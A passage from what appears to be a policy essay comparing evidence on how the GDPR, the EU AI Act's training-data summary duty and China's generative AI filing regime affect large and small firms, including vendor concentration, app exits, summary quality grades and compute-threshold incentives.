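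In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent. On the usual measure, the sum of squared market shares, that is like three vendors going from shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent to 54, 23 and 23.

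Most of the rise came from vendors that use personal data, and from growth in the relative shares of vendors owned by Facebook and Google. A uniform law can thus favour large companies even if it doesn't mention size. One plausible reason is that websites are responsible for choosing vendors that comply, and they trust well-known vendors more.

The law was also partly meant to reduce the number of vendors, since each vendor a website drops is one fewer company receiving data about its visitors. The 15 percent drop therefore includes both costs and benefits, which the study does not separate.

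Johnson and colleagues report that vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their previous levels by the end of 2018, but the change persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. Regulators with limited staff evidently create something like risk tiers in practice even when the law treats companies alike.

### Investment and apps after the GDPR

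Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). After the GDPR took effect, the number of deals closed by European technology ventures and the amount raised per deal both fell relative to those elsewhere. A 2018 version of the study estimated the relative declines at 17.6 percent for the number of deals and 39.6 percent for the average deal size.

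This comparison can exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves €10 million from a European company to an American one, the gap between the two regions widens by €20 million, although Europe has lost only €10 million. American companies with European customers also have to comply with the GDPR, which biases the comparison toward understating the loss. The study measures the short run, and some investors may have waited to see how strictly authorities would apply the law.

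Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a more severe effect on smartphone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The researchers estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The loss of new apps matters more than the exit of existing ones, many of which had few users. Nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also eliminates some that would have succeeded. The researchers estimate that the law reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

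Nearly every app in the store was available to Europeans, so there was no good comparison group unaffected by the law. Google also removes apps that break its own rules, so the GDPR may not have caused every departure. Even if the true effect were half as large, it would support Hacker's worry about small developers more strongly than any cost estimate for the AI Act does. But an app is often one person's project, whereas anyone who trains a general-purpose model has already spent a lot of money.

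### Summaries of training data

Some direct evidence now exists on how model providers respond to the AI Act's baseline duties. Most of it concerns the public summary of training content, because outsiders cannot check the technical documentation.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers have to describe the public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data they used. They also have to list the websites from which they collected the most material, though smaller companies may list fewer.

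The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin searches for these summaries and grades them. In January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, its researchers found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the number had risen to 39, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). At the beginning of December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80. Most providers evidently waited to publish until fines became possible.

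The number of missing summaries also grew, from 20 to 46, and the share of listed models with a summary fell from 66 percent in August to 63 percent in December. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four. Of the providers with missing summaries, only IBM, Almawave, Writer and ServiceNow have published none, while 28 providers have published at least one. Most of the listed providers seem to know about the duty but fulfil it unevenly. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

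These shares are rough. AIAL calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and OpenAI would not owe a separate summary for Sol if it were only a modified version of Luna. The 80 also include old Microsoft models whose summaries are not due until August 2027. But Alibaba and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, appear neither among the published summaries nor among the missing ones. Small developers that nobody looked for would also be absent.

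### Whether the summaries are any good

AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December. "Transparency" measures whether a summary is clear, complete and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether a reader can find, understand and act on it.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

The typical summary contains information that a copyright holder can do little with. In August, AIAL found that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. The archive changes over time, so a publisher cannot tell whether its articles were included. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requests them. Some providers wrote that they "may use" a filter for illegal content, which leaves open whether they did. AIAL accuses most providers of trying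 to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations".

The grades do not measure legal compliance, however, because AIAL's method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a provider that meets only the legal minimum loses points. One evaluator scored each of the first summaries and a second then checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreement. As with the reviewers in the German startup study, the second evaluator might have scored the summaries differently without seeing the first one's scores.

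The best transparency grades went to small or publicly funded developers. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received an A+ or A, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral received C+ or C. If documentation mainly burdened small companies, one would expect the opposite. However, small developers of open models often publish their data anyway, and Bria AI trains only on licensed material, which the template requires little information about. Large developers have more sources to describe and more copyright lawsuits to fear. The grades also leave out any small developers who ignored the duty.

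Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's first formal requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, says there were more than 30 recipients. It adds that the copyright questions went especially to providers that had skipped voluntary talks or published no summary. If the Commission accepts vague summaries after these requests, other providers will have little reason to write better ones.

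### Filings in China

China requires companies to complete a filing before they open a generative AI service to the public, and this uniform duty has not prevented hundreds of companies from entering the market. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since.

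The count is a poor measure of quality, because the regulator does not publish how many applications it rejected or how many companies gave up. The technical standard behind the filings requires a company to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. The company must also show that its model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. Officials can check these figures easily, but the standard mostly covers forbidden content, including political content, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computers.

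Companies that build an application on a model that has already been filed can usually register the application with a local office, which is simpler than filing. By March 2025, 159 had done so. Even this nearly uniform system therefore treats companies that supply a model differently from those that adapt one.

### A few large developers and many small ones

The bunching studies rely on thousands of firms, and there are far too few large AI models for a statistical test to find an excess just below the EU's threshold. The AI Office can do better by asking a provider for its training plans. If a company planned a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations and stopped at 9.8 × 10^24, its internal documents should show why.

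The pressure to stay below a threshold also differs greatly between developers. If the upper tier's duties cost $20 million a year, they would equal 0.05 percent of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the summer of 2026, and would hardly change the company's training plans. But at the prices used earlier, training a model at the EU threshold costs only about $14 million. A developer for whom that is a major investment would more than double its costs by crossing the threshold. Middle-sized developers are therefore the most likely to avoid the threshold deliberately, although a large one might still want to avoid outside scrutiny.

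As training becomes more efficient, the largest developers' new models can fall below the threshold. A law could address this by applying the "once in, always in" policy from American pollution rules to developers. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would then owe the upper-tier duties for its later models of similar or greater capability, however little compute they took. Industry's objection to the pollution policy has less force here, because a factory that cuts its emissions deserves some reward, while using less compute does not by itself make a model safer.

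The GDPR studies are more relevant to the many companies that adapt other people's models. The EU exempts most of them from the duties of model providers, so the law is unlikely to drive them out directly, as the GDPR apparently did with some apps. But they still have to choose a supplier, and they depend on its documentation to meet their own obligations. If they behave like the websites in 2018, they will prefer the biggest suppliers because large legal departments reassure them. A researcher could test this by recording which models European companies build on before and after August 2026. The test should run for at least a year, since the overall change in the vendor market after the GDPR disappeared within about seven months.
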